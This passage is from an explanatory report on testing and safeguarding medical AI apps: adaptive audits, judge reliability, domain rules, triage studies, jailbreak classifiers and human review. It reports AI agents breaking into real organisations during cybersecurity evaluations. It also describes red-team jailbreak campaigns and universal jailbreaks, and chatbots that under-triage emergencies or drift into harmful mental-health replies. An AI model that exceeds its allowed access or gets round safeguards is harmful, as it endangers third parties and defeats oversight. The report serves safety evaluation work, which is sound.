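There is little evidence yet on how well either procedure works. Trabilsy and colleagues call PIEE conceptual, say that validation is under way, and acknowledge that it may take a lot of clinicians' time. GovTech's pilot covered two chatbots. The developers found problems early enough to address them before public release, but the case study gives no scores from before and after the repairs.

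### Why a test at release goes out of date

A test at release provides evidence about one combination of model, instructions, data and use. The model can later change without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but in 50 of 112 batches the provider supplied the older Claude Opus 4.8, mostly with no visible sign. In 12 of those 50 batches, the change followed a refusal by the model.

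The substitutions were also uneven. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in the collection on cloud systems but 32% in the one developers had used to tune the rules. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. If something similar happened at a hospital, an untested model might handle most requests of one kind while the overall failure rate hardly changed.

Switching to a different version of a judge can greatly change how many harmful cases it misses. If a clinic kept a fixed set of 100 harmful cases and its judge changed as much as another of Yang's judges did between two versions, misses would rise from about 4 to about 17. A weekly run would probably reveal the problem within days, whereas the test done at release would still show the old result.

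The clinic therefore needs to run its tests on a schedule as well as after the changes it knows about. It should also record which model version answers each call, because the name in the settings may not identify a specific version. When Yang requested "deepseek-chat", a model called "deepseek-v4-flash" answered all 1,638 calls. A contract that fixes the version would help, but the patients, their records and the list of available drugs would still change.

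### A medical audit that adapts its questions

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit that creates many of its cases as it runs. Pan and colleagues argue that a fixed medical exam soon loses its value because developers train their models to do well on it. They audited 15 models for four kinds of risk. They tested a sixteenth only for robustness, which is whether a model still answers correctly when the question is changed.

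The failure rates are high for every risk, but they come from quite different procedures.

| Risk | Starting material | What the test agents changed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, exam questions | 100 questions per model that it had answered correctly | Up to five rounds of changes, chosen in light of earlier answers | 94% for the median model |
| Robustness, open-ended cases | 192 cases, given to the six best models | One rewrite, aimed at something the model had got right | 76% on average |
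| Privacy | 81 requests that would break privacy law | Nothing | 86% on average |
| Bias | 415 clinical questions | One change, chosen in light of the first answer | 81% for the most effective kind of change |
| False medical claims | 131 prompts that had misled older models | Nothing | 74% on average |

The exam questions came from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The median model answered 86% of them correctly, or 80% when instructed that more than one option could be right. A test agent could then change a question in six ways: replace the correct option with a statement such as "none of the options are correct", reverse the question, add more options, add an irrelevant story, add a misleading hint, or insert an impossible measurement such as a body temperature of 48 °C.

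After each answer, the agent chose its next change or combination of changes and applied it to the original question, so distortions would not build up. It stopped at the first failure or after five rounds. Almost all the models failed within three rounds on most questions. The most robust, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69% of the questions it had initially answered correctly.

Two board-certified physicians checked samples of 100 changed questions to see whether they still made medical sense and had a correct answer. They accepted 96% of the reversed questions and 97% of those with impossible measurements, but only 86% of those with added options.

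For the open-ended cases, Pan and colleagues used HealthBench, in which physicians have written criteria for a good answer, such as sending the patient to an emergency department. The agent picked a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the case once to try to make the model violate it. This succeeded about three-quarters of the time. The best model had scored only 42% on the original cases. After the rewrite, the six models' failure rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

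In the privacy test, users asked for help with tasks such as writing an email that disclosed more about a patient than the recipient needed to know. The models complied with 86% of these requests, even though they were undisguised. An explicit instruction to follow American and European privacy law reduced the rate to 67%. Pan and colleagues then reworded the requests for the models that had responded best to that instruction, and the average rate rose to 91%. Calling these failures "leaks" is slightly misleading, because the models mostly failed to notice that the user should not have been sharing the information, a mistake that trained clinicians also make.

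The 81% figure for bias covers only questions to which the agent had added a sentence that encouraged a common error of judgement, such as deferring to a senior doctor. Pan and colleagues asked each clinical question five times, took the majority answer, then changed the question and asked five more times. If the majority answer changed, they counted it as bias. Changes to the patient's identity, language or emotional tone each altered the answer in about 24% of cases.

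So the headline figure mostly measures how suggestible the models are, and the evidence of discrimination is in the lower figures. It would still be alarming if a model changed its recommendation in one case in four because of who the patient is, although the agent deliberately chose the label most likely to cause a change. The questions also gave little clinical detail and often had no single correct answer, so a changed answer was not necessarily worse.

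To test for false medical claims, Pan and colleagues used prompts that had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce errors every time, so the 74% describes performance on prompts already known to cause errors. Models that reason at length before answering did slightly worse than the others, with a raw error rate of 68.7% against 64.7%. Pan and colleagues attribute this to early false premises that the models carried through their reasoning.

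### Why 94% is not a rate of harm

The agent had several chances to make a model fail on each question, and one failure was enough. If a model has a chance p of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With five attempts per question, a model that fails 43% of the time on each attempt will fail at least once on 94% of questions, and one that fails 10% of the time will do so on 41%. The formula doesn't describe the audit exactly, because the agent learned from earlier answers and often needed fewer than five rounds. But it shows why a failure rate under search means little unless the testers also report how hard they searched. A patient with a question about methotrexate may ask only once or twice, and doesn't choose the wording to mislead the model.

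The 94% also includes cases in which the model kept its original answer, because three of the six changes gave the question a new correct answer. For example, if the agent inserted an impossible temperature, the correct answer became an added option stating that the text contained false information, and a model that gave its original diagnosis failed. Ignoring an impossible measurement is a weakness, but it is different from abandoning a correct diagnosis.

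Flawed questions probably inflated the rate a little further. The physicians rejected 14% of the sampled questions with added options, and a model can fail on a flawed question even when it has no underlying weakness. Because the agent kept trying until the model failed, flawed questions were more likely to end up among the recorded failures than they would be in a test with one attempt each.

Many medical tests of this type use situations that would seldom arise in a clinic. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 robustness studies and found that only 11 used questions or tasks that a practising clinician might plausibly give a model. They classed a 2025 preprint of the Pan audit as implausible because it relied on deliberate misrepresentation, and recorded it as a multiple-choice test with no expert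 involvement. The criticism applies less to the published audit, which includes open-ended cases and checks by physicians.

An earlier exercise in which people tried to make ChatGPT fail on medical topics produced a much lower rate. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* reports that 20.1% of the responses were inappropriate, and about half of those contained hallucinations. The 20.1% isn't a rate of harm either, since the testers were trying to provoke errors and no patient acted on the answers. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how often dangerous cases arise in ordinary use, how often the application gets them wrong, and how often a safeguard or clinician stops the error.

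The audit's results are more useful for comparing models and deciding what to fix. Under the same search, o4-mini did much better than most other models. Reversed questions caused more exam failures than any other single change, about 60% on average, so a developer could work on that weakness first.

### Have newer models done better?

The commercial models in the Pan audit date from August 2024 to June 2025, so all were more than a year old when the study appeared in July 2026. Feier and colleagues included the somewhat newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which averaged 0.979 and 0.973 on a scale from 0 to 1 over the 690 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.1 nevertheless scored 0 on at least one scenario, which barely affected its average. Feier and colleagues argue that a model's worst results are a better indicator of clinical risk than its average.

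These scores look so much better than Pan's mainly because the tests were different. GPT-4o, which was included in both, averaged 0.948 in the study by Feier and colleagues, but in Pan's exam test every model failed on at least 69% of the questions it had first answered correctly. Feier and colleagues fixed their scenarios in advance, and no agent kept changing a case until the model failed. They also work for John Snow Labs, a vendor of healthcare AI, and their judge, GPT-5, scored its own responses as well as those of other models.

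UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes MedGuard, a later test that produced less favourable results. It tested 16 models on 1,000 fixed questions about fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to error and manipulation. All the models did better on ordinary medical knowledge than on these questions. They did worst when the researchers changed only a patient's race or ethnicity and asked them to predict costs or the risk of death. Consistency scores on this task averaged 0.11 out of 1, and no model scored above 0.5. Five medical professionals who answered 200 of the questions did better on average than the four models chosen for comparison. Instructing the models to behave safely helped only a little, and not consistently.

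Results from outside medicine are more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports on an automated attacker that OpenAI used to train and test its models against hostile instructions hidden in material they read. In one test on situations kept out of training, the attacker's success rate fell with each newer model, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. Developers can evidently make some attacks much less likely to work. A hospital can't infer from this result whether GPT-5.6 would detect an impossible blood pressure, and none of these studies ran an adaptive medical test on a model from 2026.

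### Conversations that become dangerous gradually

Most of these tests judge one answer at a time. In mental health, each reply may seem kind and reasonable while the conversation as a whole makes someone worse. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whole conversations. It combines five vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or agreement with a false belief. One language model played each of the 30 resulting users and looked for a safety failure while staying in character. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations in total.

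A conversation ended when the simulated user found a failure or after ten exchanges. A model judge then rated the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). Scores generally rose as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. They were lowest overall for users with obsessive-compulsive disorder, except when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or plan something risky. Simulated users with no mental-health vulnerability also received much safer replies.

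Newer models were usually safer than older ones from the same company, but Grok was the exception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. The simulated user and the judge were both Claude models, so Weilnhammer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. They say this rules out favouritism as the reason for its lead. That seems too strong, because they compared the new score with the other chatbots' scores under the original judge.

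In a further experiment, the researchers took conversations that had gone wrong, replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, and let the conversations continue. The chatbot's later replies were also safer, and the difference was still detectable after five exchanges. A safeguard that detects the first bad reply could therefore be worth building. An output check that evaluates only one message at a time would miss much of what this audit found.

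The users were simulated, and the researchers tested the models directly, without the safeguards that companies may add to their consumer products. The University of Oxford, whose researchers helped lead the study, warns against treating the findings as estimates of how often such conversations happen in ordinary use.

### What happens when the judge is wrong

Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 clinicians to rate individual replies and found a correlation of 0.49 between their 488 ratings and the judge's. The correlation between two clinicians rating the same reply was 0.41. The judge's ratings therefore predicted a clinician's ratings about as well as another clinician's did, though neither predicted them well. When clinicians disagree this much, making the judge more precise won't resolve which replies count as failures, so the hospital has to decide.

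Two judges from different companies rated whole conversations, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.91. This agreement could partly reflect shared mistakes, because Yang found that judges from different developers often miss the same harmful actions.

The judges in the Pan audit agreed with physicians on 96% of the open-ended cases and 93% of the privacy cases, but the detector for false medical claims was right only 82% of the time. When Pan and colleagues switched that detector from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, its agreement with physicians fell from 0.64 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

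Testers can correct a measured failure rate if they know how often the judge errs. The outputs that a judge flags consist of the real failures it catches plus the sound answers it flags by mistake. Solving for the real failures gives

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Pan and colleagues applied a correction of this kind. Their detector missed about 17% of false claims and wrongly flagged about 20% of sound answers. Their averages for commercial and open models, 62.6% and 72.5%, imply that it flagged about 66.6% of answers overall. The formula gives (0.666 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.17 − 0.20), or about 74%, which probably explains why the reported overall rate is higher than either average.

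The correction is much less helpful once a system makes few errors. Suppose an app makes false claims in 1% of its answers and the clinic uses the same detector. The detector would flag about 21% of answers, and roughly 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. A small change in its false-alarm rate could then hide a doubling of real errors. As the app improves, the clinic needs a better detector or more human checking to tell whether the app is still improving.

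### Tests that developers learn and hazards that nobody lists

Training a system on its failures improves it but makes those failures less useful as a test. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train their models to handle the specific changes used in the audit. The agent writes new questions each time, but it has only six ways to change them. The same worry applies to *GPT-Red*, since GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from the system that later tested it. GPT-5.6's developers also tested it on attacks by people and reported improvement there too, which is better evidence that the model had learned something general.

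A clinic can partly protect itself by hiding some tests from the app's developers and regularly writing new ones for the same hazards. If the app passes every old methotrexate case but fails new ones, the developers have fixed those cases but not the underlying weakness. The permanent test collection is still worth rerunning because an old failure can return after an update, but it shouldn't be the only source of the safety score.

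Hazards nobody thought of are harder to deal with. If the clinic's list includes wrong doses and wrong intervals, a test agent can produce thousands of variations on both without creating a patient whose latest blood test shows failing kidneys. The score would improve while that danger remained. Goh, Khoo and colleagues warn that a perfect safety score does not mean zero risk, partly because it covers only what the testers chose to examine. They add that an application with a poor score may still be safe to use, since safeguards such as requiring users to log in may discourage abuse.

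One remedy is to involve people with different kinds of expertise. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* describes teams of clinicians, computer scientists and ethicists who found a wider range of weaknesses by examining a system from several points of view. A kidney specialist, for example, might think of the blood test at once. Reports of errors and near misses from actual use can also add hazards to the list, but by then the app may already have put a patient at risk.

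### Keeping the test away from real systems

An agent with tools can do real damage during a test. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated that case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

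A careless test of a prescription app could send a real pharmacy an order for a lethal dose. The testers should use a separate copy of the app with invented patients, a simulated pharmacy and passwords that don't work anywhere else. Before the first dangerous case runs, someone should confirm that an order from the test copy can't reach a real pharmacist.

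## What do safeguards built for one domain add?

A general safety filter is unlikely to catch a wrong dose, because whether "60 mg twice a day" is dangerous depends on the drug and the patient. A safeguard can detect the error only if it includes that knowledge. For a domain-specific safeguard, clinicians or engineers supply the rules and hazards of their field, and programmers build them into the application.

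### Six ways to use knowledge of a field

The simplest domain safeguard is to narrow the task. A clinic can restrict its app to renewing prescriptions that a doctor has already written, for drugs on an approved list, as Utah's renewal service does. The app then can't start a patient on a new drug, however persuasively the patient asks. Narrowing the task also makes other safeguards easier to write. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed 80 sets of tests for the security and safety of agents. Only seven stated their requirements precisely enough for anyone to check whether an agent had met them. Of those, five had rules for everything the agent did, and all five were for agents with a limited job, such as changing airline bookings. A pharmacist could make a decent start on listing what a prescription renewal app must never do, but nobody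 could write a complete list for a general assistant.

A clinic can also make the app answer only from vetted sources. The app searches an approved collection, such as a hospital dosing guide, and gives the model the relevant passages with an instruction to use nothing else. If the search finds nothing suitable, the app should pass the question to a person. Clinicians control the source material, but the model still writes the answer and may misread a passage or add a detail from its training. Displaying the approved passage word for word avoids these errors, though the passage may not quite fit the question.

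A rule-based check, like the one on methotrexate's weekly interval, works only if someone can state its condition exactly. Otherwise, developers can train a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, on harmful and harmless examples from one field. A classifier can detect a danger in wording that nobody anticipated, but its mistakes are harder to predict than a rule's.

An escalation trigger is a condition under which the application must hand the case to a person. Clinicians might choose chest pain, pregnancy or a missing blood test. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that low confidence reported by the model itself would be a poor trigger. The chatbots rated how urgently psychiatric patients needed care and how confident they were in each rating. They reported high confidence 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies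 whose urgency they underestimated, so a trigger based on low confidence would have escalated none of those 23.

The clinic can also limit what the app can do, for example by letting it read blood tests but not change them, or by capping the quantity it can order. A cap can reduce the harm when every check on the order has failed. If the app can order only four weekly doses of methotrexate, a patient who misunderstands the label could still take them on four consecutive days, which would be dangerous, but less so than having six months' supply at home.

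### Checking one dose

Suppose the app also renews an injected blood thinner, for which too high a dose causes bleeding and too low a dose allows clots. The limits in this example are invented. The clinic's pharmacist writes three rules:

- A single dose must not exceed 1 mg per kilogram of body weight.
- The patient may have two doses a day, but only one if her kidney function is below 30 millilitres per minute.
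- The app must block the order if her record lists a drug that increases bleeding, such as ibuprofen.

The app estimates kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The standard Cockcroft–Gault formula is

kidney function = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine)

with weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. For women, the app multiplies the result by 0.85.

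The patient is 80, weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7, so her kidney function is 60 × 60 ÷ (72 × 1.7) × 0.85, or 25. The model proposes 60 mg twice a day. That dose satisfies the weight rule exactly but breaks the kidney rule, so the app rejects the order and returns the reason. The model then proposes 60 mg once a day. Her record lists no interacting drugs, so the new order passes.

Suppose a receptionist had entered her weight in pounds, so that the record showed 132 kg. The weight rule would allow doses of up to 132 mg. The kidney formula also uses weight, so her estimated kidney function would rise from 25 to 55 and the app would allow two doses a day. She could receive more than four times the correct daily amount without any rule being broken. A single data-entry error would have made two of the three rules ineffective, a small example of a common-cause failure.

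| Problem with the order | Can a rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| Dose too high for the recorded weight | Yes |
| Two doses a day despite poor kidney function | Yes, if the record contains a recent blood test |
| Blood test missing or a year old | Yes, if the pharmacist has set an age limit for tests |
| Weight entered in pounds | Only with an extra rule, such as a comparison with her previous weight |
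| Patient buys ibuprofen at a supermarket | Not from the record, though a rule can require the app to ask her |
| Patient mentions unusual bruising in her message | Not reliably |
| Patient no longer needs the drug | No, unless the record gives an end date |

More rules won't solve the bruising case. A programmer could escalate every message containing "bruise" or "bleeding", but that would miss a patient who writes that her toothbrush keeps turning pink. A classifier or a clinician is more likely to recognize this as bleeding. Whether to stop the drug then depends on weighing her risk of a clot against her risk of bleeding, and the clinic has no fixed rule that decides this for every patient.

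Rules can also block a correct order. A specialist may have good reasons for exceeding the usual dose, so the clinic needs a way for a named clinician to override the rule, and a record of who did so.

### How many requirements can become rules?

To find out how much rules can enforce, the Carnegie Mellon team examined the requirements for three agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for electronic medical records. After leaving out statements that weren't really requirements on the agent, the team judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the remaining 126, or 74%.

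The team considered six mechanisms. Code can check the details of an action, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. It can reject an output in the wrong format, require the user's explicit confirmation, or replace the model's wording with a fixed message. Only five of the 93 requirements needed more elaborate code, which can enforce the order of steps or track where private information may go.

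None of the six code-based mechanisms could enforce a neutral tone, prevent the model from making up information, make it follow a conversational procedure or replace common sense. For instance, the airline's agent was not supposed to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. The team notes that a programmer could make this requirement enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but this would also block it for a customer who asks for "some money back".

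The team then ran the agents with and without the rules.

| Agent and model | Requirements that code could enforce | Tasks with a violation, without rules | Task success without rules | Task success with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

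Violations fell to zero in every case with the rules switched on, but this was guaranteed because the team counted only violations that the rules block. The rate at which models broke requirements written in their instructions is more informative. Even GPT-5 broke a requirement in at least a fifth of tasks, and the medical-records agent did so in 62% of tasks when simulated users deliberately pushed it to.

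With the rules in place, the agents' success rates at their tasks also rose in all four comparisons. The improvements for the airline agent were small enough to be due to chance, while those for the car and medical-records agents were statistically significant. After reading records of the runs, the team suggested that a blocked agent learns from the error message why its action failed and tries a permitted one. In the blood-thinner example, the model similarly corrected its order after the kidney rule rejected it.

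Giving the medical-records agent narrower tools also reduced violations before the team added any rules. In the original test, the agent could send almost any request to the records system, and it broke a requirement in 39% of tasks. With eight tools for specific purposes, that fell to 23%. Task success also fell, from 64% to 59%, and recovered only when the team added the rules.

Medicine had by far the lowest share of enforceable requirements, at 60%. Its requirements were also the least realistic, because language models had written them. The team judged that code could enforce 34 of them but implemented only 23. One was already in place, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the team lacked, such as the correct dosage units for different drugs. So the experiment is good evidence for rules on matters such as authorisation, but it left out the dosing rules that a prescription app would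 need most. The 74% also counts every requirement equally, though a ban on made-up medical facts may matter more than several rules about formatting.

### ChatGPT Health and its crisis alerts

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers the public's medical questions, in January 2026. Its domain-specific safeguard for suicide risk is an alert that should direct users in high-risk situations to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product within days of its launch and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care.

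Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, an account from the researchers' own institution, describes 60 cases across 21 specialties, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was. The researchers then presented every case in 16 variants, for a total of 960 tests. Some variants changed the patient's race or gender, some added an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and some added a person who played down the symptoms.

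ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians had. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later test of chatbot triage, cites the study's finding that it also recommended overly urgent care for 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home. The product did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

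The crisis alerts appeared more consistently in lower-risk cases than in cases where users described specific plans to harm themselves, even though a specific plan is a sign of greater danger. A hospital that checked only whether the product had a suicide safeguard would have missed this problem.

OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect normal use. A spokesperson said the product was meant for ongoing conversations in which users can add information, according to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*. OpenAI also said that follow-up questions can change the assessment of risk, Gizmodo reported. The researchers did require the product to choose immediately from four options, A to D, even if it would normally have asked a question first.

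In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) found some support for OpenAI's complaint. They tested five general models on 17 cases, including an asthma attack. In the asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models answered correctly in both formats. The original researchers may therefore have recorded some failures that a patient would never have seen.

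This replication was partial and did not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region. Language models wrote the cases and graded the free-text answers. Natural messages raised accuracy across all 17 cases only modestly, from 63.6% to 70.1%. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original study's wording, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the asthma attack as an emergency in 7 of 16 variants. They conclude that the 51.6% is not a stable estimate of how the product behaves in ordinary use, but they don't claim that ordinary use is safer.

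The figure also depends heavily on two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Sixteen variants of one asthma case can help show whether a patient's race changes the advice, but they cover only one emergency. The percentage might have been quite different with other diseases.

Longer conversations don't necessarily improve a chatbot's advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested medical chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India with simulated patients who replied over several turns. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but then de-escalated. Single-message tests don't detect this failure, and it would have scored well on measures of user satisfaction. These were different products from ChatGPT Health, but the result weakens the argument that follow-up questions will correct a poor first assessment. The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions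 of ChatGPT Health.

OpenAI's objection is much less convincing for the crisis alerts. The researchers used the same template throughout, so the answer format doesn't easily explain why alerts were more reliable when the risk was lower. Developers could test for this problem without first agreeing on the ideal number of alerts, by writing the same case at several levels of danger and checking that the alert rate never falls as the danger rises.

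### Blocking help with chemical and biological weapons

Unlike most patients using a medical app, who want the right answer, someone seeking help with a chemical weapon wants to get past the safeguards and may try thousands of times. Anthropic has built classifiers to counter such attempts and has published more about their performance than most developers of domain-specific safeguards have about theirs.

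*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that defined which content to block and which to permit, and used it to generate many training examples for two classifiers. One checked the user's message, and the other checked the model's answer as it was generated. Anthropic also used a large pool of harmless messages and answers to reduce false alarms. When a new threat emerges, the company can revise the constitution and generate new examples.

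Anthropic invited the public to attack this version and reported that one person or team found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many dangerous questions. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. Its main change is an "exchange classifier", which judges an answer together with the question that prompted it. A classifier that reads only the answer may miss one that seems harmless by itself but is dangerous in context.

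The researchers asked testers to get answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers recorded a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. An answer was sufficiently detailed if it scored at least half as high as one from a model with no safeguards.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 attempts |
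|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The discovery rate halved, but the comparison between the first two systems relies on only two discoveries against the exchange classifier. If both systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable would still occur about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed for the two-stage version. An improvement is plausible given the design, but its size is uncertain.

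The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the separate checks. To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which screens all traffic and passes about 10% to the more accurate one. A flag at the first stage leads only to a second check, so the first stage can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone.

The final design made the first stage cheaper still by using a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, inside its network. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

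probability of harm = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The calculation takes very little extra compute because the model has already produced the activations. During training, the researchers average the score over several neighbouring pieces of text, so that one odd word doesn't make a whole answer look dangerous. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. In tests on a fixed collection of attacks, the probe and the classifier appeared to pick up different signals.

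Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on Anthropic's real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those may have been genuine attacks, so the rate of wrongful refusals should be at most 0.05%. The system needed one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. Given the first version's 23.7% overhead, this implies roughly 1% extra computing, although the estimate mixes figures from different models.

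Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the successor systems. Nobody found a strategy that made the final one answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Getting all eight answers is a demanding target, and an attacker may need only one. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without probes, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. All the paper's authors work at Anthropic, and language models graded the answers.

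A clinic's dosing classifier is unlikely to achieve such a low false-alarm rate. Very few messages to a general chatbot relate to chemical weapons, so most harmless ones are easy to recognise. But nearly every message to a prescription app concerns drugs and doses, and a dangerous order may differ from a safe one by a single word. Anthropic's classifier would not catch that order, because its constitution covers weapons.

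### When a controller can refuse the model

A language model can help run a machine without controlling it directly. The model proposes a movement or a setting, and a conventional controller, which uses fixed code and its own sensors, decides whether to carry it out. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a version of this in robotics, called shielding. A learned system chooses the action, but a separate component can block it, so enforcing a rule such as "don't touch the stove" doesn't depend on how well the learned system was trained.

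Suppose a model directs a delivery cart around a hospital, and the controller must keep the cart away from the stairs. The controller measures the cart's position and speed, predicts the effect of the model's command and checks whether the cart could still stop in time. At speed v, with a maximum braking rate of d, the stopping distance is

v² / 2d

A cart that travels at 2 metres per second and can slow by 1 metre per second every second needs 2 metres to stop. The controller must therefore start braking at least 2 metres from the stairs, even if the model's command is to continue. If it waits until the next command would take the cart over the edge, the cart will not be able to stop in time. A real controller would add a margin for sensor error and a slippery floor.

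The same arrangement could protect a chemical reactor. A language model might suggest raising the temperature to increase output, but the controller would refuse any setting above a fixed maximum. This works only if the model can't change the maximum and the controller reads the temperature from its own sensor rather than from the model.

Physical controllers have two advantages over the safeguards in a prescription app. Engineers can often express the danger as a speed, a force or a temperature, whereas the danger of a prescription may depend on facts that nobody has recorded. Many machines can also stop safely. A stopped cart is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a patient who doesn't get her blood thinner may have a stroke. Some machines lack this second advantage, since an infusion pump that stops whenever its controller detects a problem could be as dangerous as one that runs too fast.

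A controller also can't detect when the model has chosen the wrong task. The hospital cart could deliver one patient's tablets to another while obeying every limit on speed and distance. The hospital would need a separate check, such as scanning the patient's wristband, to catch that mistake.

Ramnauth and colleagues have tried to apply the robotics approach to conversations that become harmful gradually. In their Grounded Observer framework, one model proposes a reply and a second component, the observer, checks the reply and the conversation so far against limits set from outside. The observer can block the reply, request another or redirect the conversation. They have used the framework for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming tense situations in schools. They don't claim an absolute guarantee, because the observer must estimate the state of the conversation and because social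 norms are hard to turn into exact conditions.

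## Do human reviewers catch what the system gets wrong?

Domain rules leave the hardest judgements to a person, such as what to do about a patient on blood thinners whose gums keep bleeding. *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders* (Triantafyllidis, Segkouli and colleagues, 2025) examined five systematic reviews covering 81 language-model tools, and all five recommended continuous human oversight. That recommendation doesn't show how many errors a reviewer will notice. Human reviewers miss some errors, as any safeguard does, and researchers have begun to measure how often.

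### Where to put the person

A clinic can require a clinician to approve every order before it goes to the pharmacy. This gives the clinician a chance to stop any error, but it also means reading every order when nearly all of them will be correct.

Reading only the escalated cases takes much less time, and a larger share of them will contain an error. However, the clinician can't catch errors in cases that weren't escalated. In the methotrexate example, nobody had written a rule about kidneys, so under this arrangement the dangerous order would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

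A clinician can also read a sample of orders after the app has sent them. This is a form of testing and not a safeguard, because it stops none of the errors in the sample. Small samples also reveal little. Suppose 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong, and a clinician who notices 60% of errors reads 50 orders chosen at random. The clinician will find nothing wrong more than half the time. Sampling is better for detecting slow changes, such as a rise in the error rate over several months.

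Clinicians can also do the work themselves and have the model check it, as in a trial in Kenya. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* gives some support for this arrangement. A combination of Gemini and GPT models found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document in cancer guidelines. It also flagged substantive mistakes that human reviewers had missed, including invalid scoring formulas and wrong definitions of tumour stages. The models did this only when instructed to audit. When asked to update a guideline, they tended to copy earlier errors, including an invalid trial number. A clinician who receives a flag still has to decide whether the model is right, so wrong advice remains a problem.

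### How many errors get through?

Suppose the app makes 1,000 recommendations and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer who reads them all and catches 60% of the errors stops 12 of the 20 and lets 8 through. More generally,

errors that get through = N × e × (1 − s × c)

where N is the number of recommendations, e is the share that are wrong, s is the share of wrong ones that reach the reviewer, and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches. When the reviewer reads everything, s is 1. The table applies the formula to the same 1,000 recommendations, with invented values for s and c.

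| Arrangement | Reviewer's time per case | Errors the reviewer sees | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads all 1,000 | 2 minutes | 20 | 60% | 8 |
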